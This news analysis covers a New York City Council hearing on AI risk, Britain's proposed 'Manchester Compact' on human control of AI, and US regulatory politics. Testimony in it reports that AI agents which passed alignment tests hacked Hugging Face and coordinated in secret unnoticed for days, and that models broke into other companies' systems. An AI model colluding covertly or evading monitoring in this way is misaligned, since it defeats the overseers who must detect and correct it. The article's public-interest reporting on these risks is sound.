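On 5 October, all 51 members of the New York City Council met to hear evidence on AI, in the first hearing of its kind there since 2022. Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* reported that Speaker Julie Menin had invited the top executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The first four companies sent policy staff. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reported that xAI, now SpaceXAI, did not attend despite a subpoena and that Menin planned to go to court.

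Coxon appeared voluntarily, while Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena. Confidentiality agreements usually exempt legally compelled testimony, so a subpoena can make it safer for a former employee to speak.

Coxon repeated his warning about losing control of AI. He said that AI now wrote most of the AI companies' code and that people no longer checked it very carefully. At the end of his time at Anthropic, he had in effect been trying to automate his own work. According to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, he said that "maybe we need some kind of slowdown on the frontier" so that scientists could work on keeping models under control. He did not ask for an outright halt.

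Kokotajlo focused on how a company would know that its safety work had failed. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as comparing the field to psychology rather than engineering, because developers train AI systems without really designing them. He said that the agents that hacked Hugging Face had done reasonably well on alignment tests, yet they had coordinated in secret and OpenAI had taken days to notice. A company could therefore think it had solved a problem when it had only applied "some duct tape that will fall off later". This was the most useful testimony for legislators because it gave them a reason not to accept good test results as proof of safety.

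Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three, but his evidence was mostly about Google. He had tried to stop a Pentagon contract that he said contained no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He sent Demis Hassabis 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures, which Hassabis passed to two senior policy staff. According to Turner, Google signed before the staff had finished evaluating his proposals, and he left in June. As his account shows, a government can also be an AI company's customer, which gives it a reason to want better models sooner.

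Menin asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know and didn't think it mattered whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, since none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to the Associated Press's *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026). None of the other companies gave a number either.

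The probability does matter, because a city might reasonably spend twenty times as much to prevent a 20% risk as a 1% risk. But Dwyer also said that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. The council could have asked to see that case for OpenAI's current models. OpenAI had admitted a month earlier that it did not know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

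Dugan, who covered the hearing for *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Menin also asked about Sam Altman's remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits. Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that as many people as possible should get the technology. Both could be right if Altman was referring to scams and lost jobs and Dwyer to extinction.

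The council was considering ten bills. One would bar companies from selling or deploying certain models in the city without outside validation and a way for a person to shut them down, with fines of up to $25,000 per instance. OpenAI's revenue was approaching $70 billion a year, so it would take in $25,000 in about 11 seconds. The fine would matter only if the city could count each sale or deployment as a separate instance. Other bills covered whistleblowers, incident reports and lawsuits over foreseeable misuse.

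The bills do not appear to have come to a final vote by early December. Even if they pass, they can control what companies sell in New York but not what companies train elsewhere. The hearing's main effect so far has been to put insiders' testimony and the companies' answers on the public record.

### Britain's "Manchester Compact"

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

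Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, a fear many insiders share. But he could have picked this up from executives, his own testing institute or the news, so researchers' influence on him is plausible but unproven. He also created and will chair a Cabinet committee on AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles before a dedicated British law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a law in September.

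The July petition asked the American government to support an international effort on the pace of AI development. Trump has refused to join any such effort, while Burnham has come closer to offering one. But the proposed Compact sets no explicit limit on the speed of development, and any agreement without the United States would leave out most of the companies whose staff signed the petition.

### Other reasons for politicians' attention

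Researchers had warned about losing control of AI for years before most politicians took an interest. Then companies began to disclose that their models had broken into other companies' systems. A hack that the developer itself has admitted is much harder for legislators to dismiss than a forecast about superintelligence.

Many voters first encountered AI through data centres that might raise their electricity bills. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the poll doesn't measure how many voters were worried about extinction and how many about a nearby substation.

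These concerns can help researchers by making politicians listen, but they may also lead to laws other than the ones researchers want. A restriction on data centres in one state might only move the computers to another state. A requirement that data centres pay for their own electricity would please many voters but barely change the pace of research.

Demands for tighter controls on chip exports grew late in the year. Leaders of both parties supported putting restrictions in the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Congress thus seemed closer to limiting China's access to computing power than to limiting how American companies use theirs.

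### Competition, money and expert opposition

The administration's main argument against regulation is that China might win the AI race. Clayton said "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Export controls partly address this concern. If they kept Chinese companies a year behind, American companies could slow down for some months without losing the lead. But most supporters of the controls want the lead for its own sake, and a government that thinks it is winning may be even less willing to slow down.

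Industry money is another obstacle. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light national rules. Brockman later signed the White House accord on OpenAI's behalf. Anthropic put $20 million into a group on the other side in February 2026. By comparison, a new campaign for a halt to all frontier development, Irreplaceable, has a "seven-figure" budget, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

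The industry has not gotten everything it wanted, despite its spending. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's safety bills, won a seat in Congress in November 2026.

Companies also lobby by drafting bills. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft that would require safety tests, incident reports and outside reviews. It would also override some state laws. Among federal agencies, only the Commerce Department could try to suspend a model, and it would need a judge's permission. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has come near the bill's threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. The government could act on a foreseeable risk before any damage occurred, but it would have to convince a judge of a danger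 that had not yet led to such harm.

Some researchers oppose such laws for reasons other than profit. Ng argues that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models, because the same model can help a doctor or a swindler. This approach works well for medical advice and fraud, but less well for the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restrictions would concentrate power. That objection is harder to answer, especially when a president would appoint the people who decide which models are safe.

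Supporters of regulation will have more votes in January. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to help. Thune and Cruz have already shown some interest. But overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans if every member voted.
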